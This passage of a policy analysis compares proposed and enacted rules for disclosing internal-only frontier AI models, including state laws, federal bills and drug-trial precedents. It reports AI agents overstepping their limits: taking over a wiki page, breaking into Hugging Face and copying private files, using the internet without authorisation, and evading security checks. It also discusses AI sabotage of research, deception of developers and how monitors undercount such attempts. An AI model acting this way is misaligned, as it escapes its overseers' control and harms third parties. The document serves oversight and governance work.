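The joint article grew out of the CSET workshop of July 2025, whose report is much more specific. Toner and colleagues list indicators of how far AI has automated AI research. Some are tests of general ability, such as how long a task a model can complete or how well it handles "messy" tasks that have no clear specification. Others test research skills, which the report ranks from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, having ideas and setting strategy. The organisers knew of no benchmarks for the two highest skills, and they suggest watching how fast AI advances through the lower ones.

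The remaining indicators come from inside the companies and include how a company divides its research spending, whom it hires, how large a task its staff will hand to AI, and how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones. The report marks which indicators seem especially easy to collect and which seem especially valuable. Only three have both marks: the size of tasks given to AI, direct measures of research progress, and researchers' own impressions. The report marks the gap between internal and public models as easy to collect but not as especially valuable. That is reasonable for forecasting automated research, but the gap deserves a higher rank for resilience because it comes closest to measuring what outsiders can't see.

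Toner and colleagues suggest two tiers of disclosure, with sensitive details for the government and a more general account for the public. American officials could ask for the information through CAISI's voluntary partnerships with companies, or demand it under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defence. Workshop participants did not agree on how much disclosure should be compulsory. Some with government experience said that companies already shared information willingly and informally. A strict legal duty might give company lawyers more say over what staff tell officials, and a fixed list of questions could go out of date.

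The Institute for Progress draws a firmer line between law and goodwill in the plan for automated research whose resilience measures the last section described. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) want five categories of information:

1. General AI capabilities and the science behind them, such as how much each kind of training contributes to progress.
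2. Performance on AI research tasks.
3. Each company's own automation of research, including the difference in capability between its internal and public models.
4. Risk management and incidents.
5. Model behaviour specifications, the documents that describe the values and rules a company wants its model to follow.

They want Congress to pass laws on the last two categories and on whistleblowers, and would leave the first three categories to the companies. They also want employees to press their leaders to publish, as OpenAI did in 2020 when it described in detail how it trained GPT-3.

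Under this division, laboratories would disclose the size of their lead only voluntarily. Fist and colleagues also say that the public interest in companies' automation of research is "extraordinary" and outweighs commercial sensitivity, which sounds like an argument for requiring disclosure by law. They may be wary of creating a regulator that someone could misuse, but a duty to publish a few figures wouldn't need much of a regulator.

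OpenAI has since provided an example of voluntary disclosure. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". This is more than most companies reveal, but The Rundown AI points out that the figure measures how long agents run, not how much useful research they produce. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in, and OpenAI's charts of success rates left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Days before Fortune's article, evidence emerged that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident the company had not disclosed. OpenAI chose to publish a flattering figure but not an embarrassing incident, which is a good reason to make incident disclosure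 compulsory, as Fist and colleagues propose.

### Three measurements and how they could mislead

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen (2026) describes measurement that is good enough for governance as the field's "most underpopulated niche". Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to help fill this gap, and discuss how easy each would be to collect, how it could mislead and how sensitive it is. They recommend using the metrics together because none tracks automation well by itself.

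**Compute efficiency** doubles if a test score that took 100 units of computing to reach last year takes 50 this year. Unusually fast gains in efficiency could be a sign that AI is speeding up research.

However, the gains can also come from better data or from more computing, because some methods work better at a larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient when researchers used 10<sup>15</sup> operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. The invention was the same, but with 30 times the computing its advantage looked about four times as large. A company that bought a lot of chips could therefore report accelerating efficiency gains without a new idea. The metric also doesn't show the best possible performance. The computing needed to score 50 per cent on a test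 may fall every year while the highest achievable score stays at 75.

**The distribution of computing** is the share of a company's computing that goes to each of training, experiments, serving customers and running models for its own staff. Suppose that staff use 10 per cent and customers 40 per cent, and a year later each group uses 25 per cent. Internal use has risen from a quarter of customer use to the same level, which suggests that AI is doing more of the research. Comparing the two helps to separate automation from ordinary growth, because a company that only doubled in size would double the amount of computing used by both groups.

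The comparison fails if something changes on the customers' side. For example, if engineers halve the computing needed to serve each customer, the ratio of internal to external use doubles even though the researchers are working as before.

Usage figures can also reveal an unannounced model. OpenAI published a chart of its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents. Spending stayed at roughly $150 to $165 into July 2026, then climbed to about $600 by late August. Willison (2026) guessed that the climb began when staff got the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a regulator who received such figures weekly could have noticed the model in early August without being told about it.

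Companies will be reluctant to publish this, and Chan and colleagues rate the data as highly sensitive. They suggest that governments collect it confidentially, perhaps as a total for the whole industry. But a total could hide a sharp rise at one laboratory, which is what a government is looking for. If one of five equally large laboratories raised its internal share from 10 to 50 per cent while the others stayed at 10, the industry's share would rise only to 18 per cent.

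**Subversion incidents** are cases where an AI system tries to undermine real research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment, planting a hidden flaw in code or manipulating test results. The company would record what the system tried to do, how staff found out, how serious it was and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. A rising number would mean the systems need more oversight, even if staff caught every attempt.

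Nobody can count the attempts that staff miss, so a laboratory can look worse after it improves. If a laboratory's models make 100 attempts in a year and its monitors catch 20 per cent, it reports 20. If the models make only 60 the next year but better monitors catch half, it reports 30, although the real number has fallen by 40 per cent. A laboratory with no monitors could report zero, however many attempts its models made.

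Another of the 14 metrics measures how often monitors notice when staff tell a model to misbehave in a controlled experiment. Dividing the reported incidents by this detection rate gives an estimated 100 incidents (20 / 0.2) for the first year and 60 (30 / 0.5) for the second. The correction is rough, since a model that hides its own misconduct may be harder to catch than one following instructions to misbehave, but it shows why a count of incidents should come with evidence about the monitoring behind it.

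### Who hears about a new model, and when?

Such metrics describe a company's research as a whole. Other proposals would have the company report on the risks of particular models, which is closer to what defenders need.

Anthropic (2026) proposed its Advanced AI Framework in June. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. At least every six months, they would publish a report on the risks of biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research. Each report would cover all the models the developer serves to outsiders and any "substantially riskier" ones that it uses internally. Developers could redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but readers should still be able to reach roughly the same conclusion as they would with all the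 information.

To Anthropic's credit, the reports would include internal models, but six months is a long time to wait. The framework requires a system card only when a developer makes a model generally available, so it would not have obliged Anthropic to publish one for Mythos Preview in April. If staff began using an internal-only model the day after a risk report, it might not be disclosed publicly until the next one. In that time, capability would grow 2.3-fold if it doubled every five months, and 64-fold if it doubled every month. Anthropic does say that reports may need to come more often if progress accelerates.

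Maheshwari and colleagues want companies to report sooner, but to a regulator. Their guide covers any internal system that is riskier than everything the developer has released, whether because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a way that makes its goals harder to check. The developer must argue that the system is safe to use, considering the means, motive and opportunity of first the AI and then a rogue employee. It must also present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion. If a new system seriously undermines the previous argument, the developer should send the regulator a full update within 14 days. It would report every quarter in any case, and publish a redacted summary. Details about rogue employees would go into a confidential annex, since those details could help such an employee.

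If Anthropic had followed this schedule from the day its staff started using Mythos Preview, a regulator would have heard about the model by 10 March, four weeks before the public announcement. Software makers would have benefited from those four weeks only if the regulator had passed the warning on.

The two proposals also differ on which incidents to report. Anthropic would require reports to a government agency within 15 days, but only for critical incidents: stolen or maliciously altered weights, catastrophic harm, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, or a model that deceives its developer in ways that greatly increase the danger. The break-in at Hugging Face would qualify only under the last of these, if at all, and the unauthorised internet use that OpenAI's staff saw in late May probably wouldn't. Maheshwari and colleagues want the threshold for reporting misbehaviour to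 be "deliberately low", so that warning signs appear before anyone has confirmed what they mean. The low threshold is better for resilience, despite the extra paperwork, because only small incidents leave time to prepare.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of questions for developers, including how long internal models usually work without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how many employees have access. The questions would cover any model that does sensitive work inside a laboratory, including models that the public can also use. Developers would also report scores on a few research benchmarks at every major internal update, or every 90 days if that came sooner.

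*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes much further. It proposes that once a laboratory uses a model internally, it must also let researchers at other laboratories use it. Unlike a report, this would let outsiders use the model under conditions that its developer did not choose. These researchers would be well qualified, but they would be direct competitors, and hospitals and software makers would still have no access. The rule might slow the race by making a secret lead worthless, or just let every laboratory automate its research at the same speed.

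| Proposal | What laboratories disclose | To whom | How often | Internal-only models covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint article in Asterisk | Safety measures, capability trends, incidents, test results | Public; auditors | Audits during and after training; the rest "quickly" | Yes, in intent |
| Toner and colleagues | Indicators of automated research | Details to government, general account to public | Not specified | Yes |
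| Fist and colleagues | Five categories, three of them voluntary | Mostly public | Not specified | Yes, but the capability gap is voluntary |
| Chan and colleagues | 14 metrics of automation, progress and oversight | Depends on sensitivity | Regularly, varying by metric | Indirectly, through company-wide data |
| Anthropic | Risk reports; critical incidents | Reports to public, incidents to an agency | Every six months; incidents within 15 days | If substantially riskier |
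| Maheshwari and colleagues | Safety argument for the riskiest internal systems | Regulator; redacted summary to public | Within 14 days of a major change, and quarterly | Yes |
| Charnock and colleagues | Capabilities, use, safeguards, internal rules | Summary to public, details to regulators and trusted outsiders | Benchmarks at each major update or every 90 days | Yes |
| *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* | Use of the model itself | Researchers at other laboratories | From the start of internal use | Yes |

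### Would more data settle the argument?

CSET warns that new data may not settle the disagreement, which is a problem for everyone who wants more data. Each side can explain away evidence for the other. If a model can do advanced mathematics but struggles with a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress will see a basic lack of general intelligence, while someone who expects explosive progress will blame clumsy software that engineers will soon fix. If AI then takes over more research tasks, the person who expects slow progress can reply that those tasks were the easy ones to describe and check.

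Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how AI progressed from early chatbots, which generated short snippets of code, to coding agents that write and edit entire files on their own. It warns that full self-improvement might make it harder for people to keep control. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, who found "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's account of its productivity.

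Charnock and colleagues mention another of Anthropic's figures, that its staff reported being four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview. How much this speeds up research depends on how much of a project's time is staff work. By Amdahl's law, projects go about three times as fast if staff work takes up 90 per cent of the time and waiting for computers takes the rest, but only 1.6 times as fast if staff work takes up half. A believer in rapid progress can assume the first and a gradualist the second, so the published figure doesn't settle their disagreement. It is also a self-report, and Toner and colleagues mention a study in which AI tools slowed some programmers down.

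In this case, though, more disclosure would help. If Anthropic published how its researchers' time divides between working and waiting, the two sides would have one less thing to disagree about. Toner and colleagues also describe different possible futures. In one, researchers keep discovering new kinds of work that AI can't do, so humans stay central even while progress is fast. In another, AI does nearly everything, but each advance takes more effort than it saves, so progress levels off. A record of which tasks people still do, together with data on compute efficiency, should gradually provide evidence for one of these futures over the others.

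Disclosure might reveal capability gains too late. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics measure automation that has already happened, and that a single task only humans can do may hold back overall progress until AI masters it. By Amdahl's law, going from 98 to 99 per cent automation would double the greatest possible speed-up, from 50 times to 100, but a chart of the share of research that AI does would show a rise of only one percentage point.

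The objection is strong against the hope that disclosure will reveal in advance whether an intelligence explosion is coming, but much weaker against disclosure for the sake of resilience. When Anthropic's partners repaired their software in the spring of 2026, they needed to know that a model could find flaws earlier ones had missed, but they didn't first have to agree on a theory of AI progress. A gradualist and someone who accepts *AI 2027* would interpret that fact, and most incidents, in the same way. The capability gap between internal and public models, together with a low threshold for reporting incidents, therefore seems the best place to start a legal duty. The more ambiguous measures of automation can stay voluntary for now.

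The joint article describes an effort to reduce the ambiguity. Its authors say they are working together on metrics that would help distinguish their two futures before either arrives. This will work best if they write down beforehand what each result would mean, since a result is harder to explain away once they have committed to an interpretation.

People may agree on what disclosed data mean and still not know how to respond. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that transparency alone is no longer sufficient, and asks for the government to have the power to block or deter dangerous deployments. It also admits that the resilience agenda for loss of control and automated research is less developed than the one for biology and hacking. A hospital that hears about a new hacking model can update its software and check its backups, but nobody has yet worked out what it should do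 if it hears that a laboratory's research has doubled in speed.

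## What do current laws and bills require for unreleased models?

Three American states have passed laws that cover AI models even if their developers never release them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of the Illinois act's duties start a year later. All three laws require the largest developers to send a state office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. But the summaries are confidential, and none of the laws requires a company to tell the public that it has a powerful model it isn't selling.

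The laws share much of their wording. Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York amended its law to bring it closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes SB 315 as modelled in large part on the other two. In each state, a frontier model is one that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model, or begun to, and that together with its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

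Congress is considering similar rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a national version of the state laws. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require companies to report dangerous capabilities as well as accidents. Its only sponsor is Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and it went to the same committee on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *US HB9477* (2026). AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists a Senate bill on tracking AI incidents that followed on 21 July.

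The table sorts the American rules by disclosure trigger.

| Rule | Training | Internal use | Release | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Nothing | Risk summary to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another schedule | Public report by the day of release | To the same office within 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Company registers | Risk summary to the Department of Financial Services every three months, or as agreed | Public report by the day of release | To the same department within 72 hours |
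| SB 315 (Illinois) | Company registers | Risk summary to the state's emergency agency every three months, or as agreed | Public report by the day of release | To the agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Voluntary consultation | Voluntary consultation | Voluntary government access up to 30 days before partners get the model | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Company registers | Risk summary to the Department of Commerce every three months, or as agreed | Public report by the day of release, with an exception for confidential releases | To the same department within 72 hours |
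| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Dangerous capabilities to the Secretary of Commerce within 7 days | Same | Same | To the Secretary within 7 days |

### Registering the company, not the model

None of these rules requires a company to report that it has started training a model. The New York and Illinois laws come closest. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but doesn't have to list any models. Once a company has filed, it can train more models without reporting them, because it only has to renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if its details change or a model changes hands. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar national register.

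New York and Illinois could improve this without passing another law, since the offices that receive the statements decide what else the form must contain. The New York State Senate also gave New York's office the power to consider further reporting requirements. If the offices required companies to list the frontier models they were training or using, and to keep the list up to date, each state would have something like the registry that Casper and colleagues want.

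All three states also require large developers to publish a framework, a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, although this duty doesn't start in Illinois until 2028. The framework must cover how the company decides whether to use a model extensively in-house, how it protects unreleased weights, and what it does about the risk that an internal model will get around its oversight. The public can therefore read how a company plans to treat an unreleased model, but can't learn from the framework whether the company has one. A state can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. From 2028, Illinois will also require an independent audit every year, and the auditor must see the unredacted documents.

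### Internal use

The internal-use summary is the most direct attempt to address models that nobody sells. Under SB 53, a large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using its frontier models internally. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The harm must result from a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

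A summary of this kind may reveal little about what a model can do. Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low, even though the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems. Both could be correct, because the risk assessment covered what the model might do inside Anthropic, where staff had safeguards. Hospitals and software makers, however, needed to know how good such models had become at hacking. A company could comply with the law by summarising its risk assessment and saying little about the model's hacking ability.

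The summary can also arrive late. Staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February. If the company reported on the last day of each quarter, California would have learned of the model by 31 March, five weeks later and one week before the public did. Had staff started on 1 April, the state might have waited 13 weeks. California also lets a developer set a different "reasonable" schedule by informing the state in writing. In New York the state office has to agree to the change, and the U.S. House of Representatives bill would require federal agreement. Requiring agreement is sensible because a company with something to hide would prefer to report less often.

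Few people would see the internal-use summary. California limits access to staff with a specific need to know and exempts these summaries from its public records law. It authorises officials to pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries, and neither does the Illinois equivalent. New York explicitly allows its office to share both kinds of report with other parts of government, which makes its version more useful for resilience.

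The California Legislature justified the secrecy by finding that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold some details, but none of the state laws provides for a short warning to the organisations that need to prepare. An emergency office can plan for an attack on its own state, but it can't patch a browser, so for most defences the visibility lag would continue after the office had read the report.

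The states' annual reports will also do little to shorten the delay. California's begin in January 2027 and cover only anonymised, combined information about incidents. New York's start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. The New York and Illinois reports can include other information that officials consider relevant to the safety of frontier models, so they could describe trends in internal use.

### Release, including release to partners

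The state laws require much more once a company deploys a model. By the day of deployment, a large developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses, the restrictions on it, its catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators in assessing those risks. An existing document, such as a system card, is enough if it contains the same information.

Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, even if the public can't buy it. No law required Anthropic to reveal Mythos Preview while only its own staff had access. SB 53 probably did require a public report when Anthropic gave the model to its Project Glasswing partners on 7 April, because they were using it to repair their own software. Anthropic published the model's system card the same day.

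An exception applies if the third party's main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This makes sense for safety testers, who need access before anyone can write a good report, but a company might describe an early customer as an evaluator. The FRONTIER Act has a more deliberate exception. It would let a developer postpone the public report on a confidential release made for security reasons, as long as the federal government got the report on time. Under this rule, Anthropic might have been able to run Project Glasswing without telling the public, which would have preserved the partners' head start while leaving everyone else without a warning.

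The executive order of June 2026 depends even more on release. Its voluntary framework gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to share it with trusted partners. An internal-only model has no such date, so the framework sets no access period for it. Developers may consult the government about models still under development, but they don't have to.

The EU AI Act requires companies to disclose information directly to regulators, whereas California requires them to publish it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The Act's duty to report serious incidents covers only models on the market. It is less clear how far its other duties apply to models that stay inside the company.

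### What counts as an incident?

Because an internal-only model never triggers a release report, an incident report may be the only detailed account of it that officials receive. The three states use the same narrow definition. A developer must report a critical safety incident if:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this causes death or injury;
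- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury; or
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

If a foreign government stole a withheld model's weights, the theft alone would not be reportable under this definition. The duty to report would probably begin only once someone had used the model to hurt people, even though the theft would have been the best warning available. Of the four kinds of incident, only the deception is reportable before anyone has suffered harm.

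The FRONTIER Act would remove the requirement of death or injury for both theft and loss of control. It would also give every frontier developer, including small ones, 72 hours to report after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. For resilience, this is the bill's biggest improvement on the state laws.

The AI Incident Reporting Act goes further. It would cover attempts by a model to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access, credible attempts to steal weights, and near misses in which only luck or an outsider's actions prevented serious harm. It would also cover capabilities that have not yet harmed anyone, such as the ability to make attacks on critical infrastructure much easier or to help people build weapons they couldn't otherwise build. The developer would have seven days to report any of these, even if it never planned to release the model. Office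 of Rep. Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* says the United States has no clear, formal way to learn when something goes wrong, and presents the bill as a remedy.

The bill would also require a developer to report evidence that a model can materially accelerate or automate the development of advanced AI, if the developer reasonably believes this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. But the requirement applies only to models that have shown this ability "when unprompted". Researchers normally tell a model what to do, so a model that doubled the speed of a laboratory's research by following instructions might not count. Deleting those two words would make the rule much more useful.

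The bill would also prevent anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it. This would reduce the fear of legal consequences that Casper and colleagues say discourages staff from writing down what they find, although the protection doesn't cover an engineer's original email. Governments also could not use the information to regulate that developer. They could still use it to respond to a danger, so officials could presumably warn hospitals. But the restriction could keep the feedback loop from reaching its last step, revising the rule.

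### Two test cases

Suppose one company builds a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, uses it for research and decides not to release it, and nobody is hurt. At another company, agents running on an internal-only model break into a third party's computers and copy private files, as happened to Hugging Face. They injure no one and cause less than a billion dollars of damage. The table shows what would be required if both companies were large developers with frontier models and all the laws and bills were in force.

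| Rule | Strong model withheld by choice | Internal-only model breaks into another company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Confidential risk summary, usually within three months | Report within 15 days, but only if the deception clause applies |
| RAISE Act | Same | Report within 72 hours, but only if the deception clause applies |
| SB 315 | Same, with annual audits from 2028 | Report within 72 hours, but only if the deception clause applies |
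| EU AI Act | Unclear | No incident report |
| Executive order | Nothing compulsory | Nothing compulsory |
| FRONTIER Act | Confidential risk summary, usually within three months | Report within 72 hours if the break-in counts as loss of control |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Report within 7 days if the government's thresholds cover the model | Same |

Officials would quickly learn what the withheld model could do only under the AI Incident Reporting Act. The Act would depend on thresholds for covered models, which the Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to set. The Secretary can't name a model that nobody outside the company has heard of, so the thresholds would have to describe capabilities in general terms, and developers would have to recognise which of their own models met them. Anthropic's experience with its weapons threshold shows that this can be difficult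 even for a company acting in good faith.

Whether these rules cover the break-in depends on how their terms are defined. Under the state laws, officials would have to decide whether the agents had deceived their developer or merely exploited a weakness in its defences, and whether this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents evaded automated security checks but made less effort to avoid humans, so lawyers could argue either way. The FRONTIER Act's term "loss of control" seems to fit agents that escape a test environment, but the bill doesn't define it.

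Shorter deadlines would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its models were responsible and told the public the next day. A 72-hour limit starting from that discovery would have expired on 23 July, and California's 15-day limit on 4 August. The delay came earlier, before staff had connected the signs. In New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act, the deadline runs from when a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. This makes it harder for a company to gain time by postponing a formal finding, but the facts must still point to an incident that meets the definition.

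A wider definition that covered the model could have helped much more. The AI Incident Reporting Act covers attempts to obtain unauthorised access to tools and systems, so OpenAI would then probably have had to report May's unauthorised internet use by early June, about five weeks before the break-in. The bill makes an exception for behaviour in tests, but only if the test was designed to elicit the behaviour and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in real use. OpenAI might have claimed this exception, but it would have been hard to justify for unauthorised internet access.

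### Laboratories and models outside the rules

The test cases assumed a large developer. The laws are weakest for a company that keeps all its models internal, because all three states define size by revenue and such a company may have very little, however much it has raised from investors. Safe Superintelligence, for example, probably earns far too little to owe any state an internal-use summary. If such a company trains a frontier model, it must still report critical incidents, but the states' civil penalties apply only to large developers.

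The FRONTIER Act only partly closes this gap. It defines a large developer as one that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million in revenue in the same period. A well-funded laboratory with no customers would still be exempt from the internal-use summaries. Anthropic's proposed framework avoids this problem by covering developers that meet either a revenue or a spending test. Congress could also avoid it by dropping the revenue test from its bill.

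Computing power is also an awkward measure of which models matter. If a laboratory discovered a training method ten times as efficient as the old one, a model that once required 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need only 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. It would be just as capable but would no longer count as a frontier model in any of the three states. A company that kept the method secret would be hiding both the progress and the reason the law no longer applied. California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year from 2027 and recommend changes to the legislature. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it, which they would need to do if training became more efficient. The AI Incident Reporting Act allows thresholds based on capability, which would be harder to define but wouldn't become outdated in this way.

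New York's law also applies only to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. That almost certainly includes any popular product, but it might not include a model used only by a few researchers in California. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, and all three states exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. A secret model built for the military could therefore be largely exempt from the state rules.

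The state penalties are small for the companies these laws cover. Each state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of any large developer's annual revenue. New York and Illinois can fine them up to $3 million for later violations. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation continued, so hiding a model for three months could cost about $90 million.

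State employees don't see everything that happens inside the companies, so the laws also rely on company staff to report problems. California and Illinois protect staff who reveal a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the model is for sale. But these provisions cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher without those duties who noticed something alarming while using an internal model would have to rely on the states' general whistleblower laws. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section of its own.

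The FRONTIER Act would add scrutiny that no state has. Licensed verifiers would examine how the very largest developers use their models internally, and emergency orders could restrict that use. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan says the bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits or incident reporting, and that this clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. One national system would be simpler for companies, and it would be stricter on theft and loss of control than what exists now. However, a state that later wanted to make companies announce their withheld models would probably have to persuade Congress first.

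## How do drugs, nuclear energy and pathogen research handle disclosure before the market?

None of the American AI laws requires a company to tell officials about a new model before its staff start using it. Some other dangerous technologies have stricter rules. Researchers must tell the US government about a new drug before the first person takes it, usually years before anyone can buy it. Nuclear reactor operators must report some faults within hours, and laboratories need permission to keep certain viruses. But each of these systems has missed something important, and later reforms only partly fixed the problems.

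### Drugs

In the United States, anyone who wants to test a new drug on people must normally send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an investigational new drug application (IND), which includes animal test results, how the drug is made, the doctors' qualifications and the trial plan. University researchers also file INDs for drugs they never intend to sell, because giving the drug to a person triggers the requirement. The IND is therefore a better precedent than most product rules for AI models that are only used internally.

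Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an application to start a drug trial takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency objects or gives permission sooner. Researchers can start if they hear nothing, so the agency can't block a trial by ignoring the application. The FDA can stop a trial before or after it begins by imposing a clinical hold. Grounds for a hold include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, and too little information in the application to assess the risk. The FDA therefore doesn't have to prove that a drug is dangerous to stop a trial.

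An FDA official can impose a clinical hold by telephone but must briefly explain the reason at the time and give a written explanation within 30 days. That is more explanation than Anthropic said it got when the government restricted two of its models in June 2026. If a trial presents an immediate and substantial danger, the FDA must terminate the investigational new drug application (IND) at once and offer a hearing afterwards.

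Once a trial is running, the Code of Federal Regulations' *IND safety reporting* gives the company 15 days to report a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, or seven days if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. The company must also report animal or test-tube results that suggest a significant risk to people, even if another laboratory did the experiment and no patient has been harmed. A report doesn't count as an admission, so the company can still deny that the drug was responsible, which should make lawyers less nervous about letting staff report.

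The reports also go to every doctor testing the drug for the company, so they hear about a danger as soon as the regulator does and can protect patients. The state AI laws don't require similar reports to hospitals and software makers.

The public learns much less. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the FDA will not disclose that an IND exists unless somebody has already made it public. People who took the drug can ask for safety reports about their own use of it. Another law requires public registration of many later trials, but not of the earliest ones (phase 1).

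This secrecy is easier to defend when the danger falls on volunteers. BioCentury's *FDA proposes IND data disclosure* describes an FDA proposal to publish safety data and trial plans for gene therapy and xenotransplantation (putting animal cells or organs into people). The agency argued that infections might spread from patients to the public. An AI model that can break into hospital computer systems is more like these treatments than like an ordinary pill, because the people at risk never agreed to the danger. By the FDA's reasoning, there is a good case for telling the public more about such models than California's confidential summaries do.

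### The TGN1412 trial

In 2006 British and German regulators approved the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. The German company TeGenero hoped to treat autoimmune diseases and a type of cancer with it. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that the volunteers received a dose 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in animals.

On the morning of 13 March, staff at a private research unit in London gave six healthy men the drug and two a placebo, one man every 10 minutes. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that all six men who received the drug had a severe inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes and were critically ill within 16 hours. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

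The regulators already knew about the drug, the trial and the animal results, but this didn't prevent the disaster because the animal results were misleading. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* (2006) reports that an expert group led by Gordon Duff concluded that the tests "did not predict a safe dose" even though they met the regulators' requirements. According to Attarwala, though, TeGenero's own brochure mentioned that the drug might cause this kind of reaction, and the company had done too few tests on human cells.

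If staff had given the drug to one man and waited until the next day, the other five would have escaped harm. The last infusion began about 70 minutes after the first, and the earliest headache came 50 minutes after an infusion. Attarwala says the first volunteer was already showing symptoms when staff treated the last. In the timing condition, V + R ≤ D, D was less than 90 minutes here. A report due within seven days could not have protected anyone in the same trial, so the safeguard had to be part of the plan.

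*Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* (Day, 2006) reports that Duff's group made 22 recommendations. The group wanted researchers to leave time between dosing one volunteer and the next, and regulators to consult outside experts about riskier drugs. It also wanted researchers to consider starting with the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people, rather than relying on the dose that seemed harmless in animals. *Beyond Body Weight* reports that the European Medicines Agency revised its guideline to require such doses for high-risk biological drugs, along with tests on human tissue and cautious dosing of the first volunteers.

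The group also suggested that regulators share unpublished safety results from abandoned or unsuccessful work, at first through a confidential database. AI companies could benefit from a similar database. Anthropic, for example, discovered its own models' break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

Harm can also appear too slowly for a short test to detect, as it did with fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. A pilot study gave it to 43 patients for two or four weeks, and an initial examination found no liver damage. In a longer trial in 1993, one patient suddenly fell ill in the thirteenth week. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients developed severe liver damage, and five of them died. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview may have been long enough to show whether the model would immediately damage the company's systems,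 but not whether its behaviour would change over weeks of work.

### Reactors and uranium

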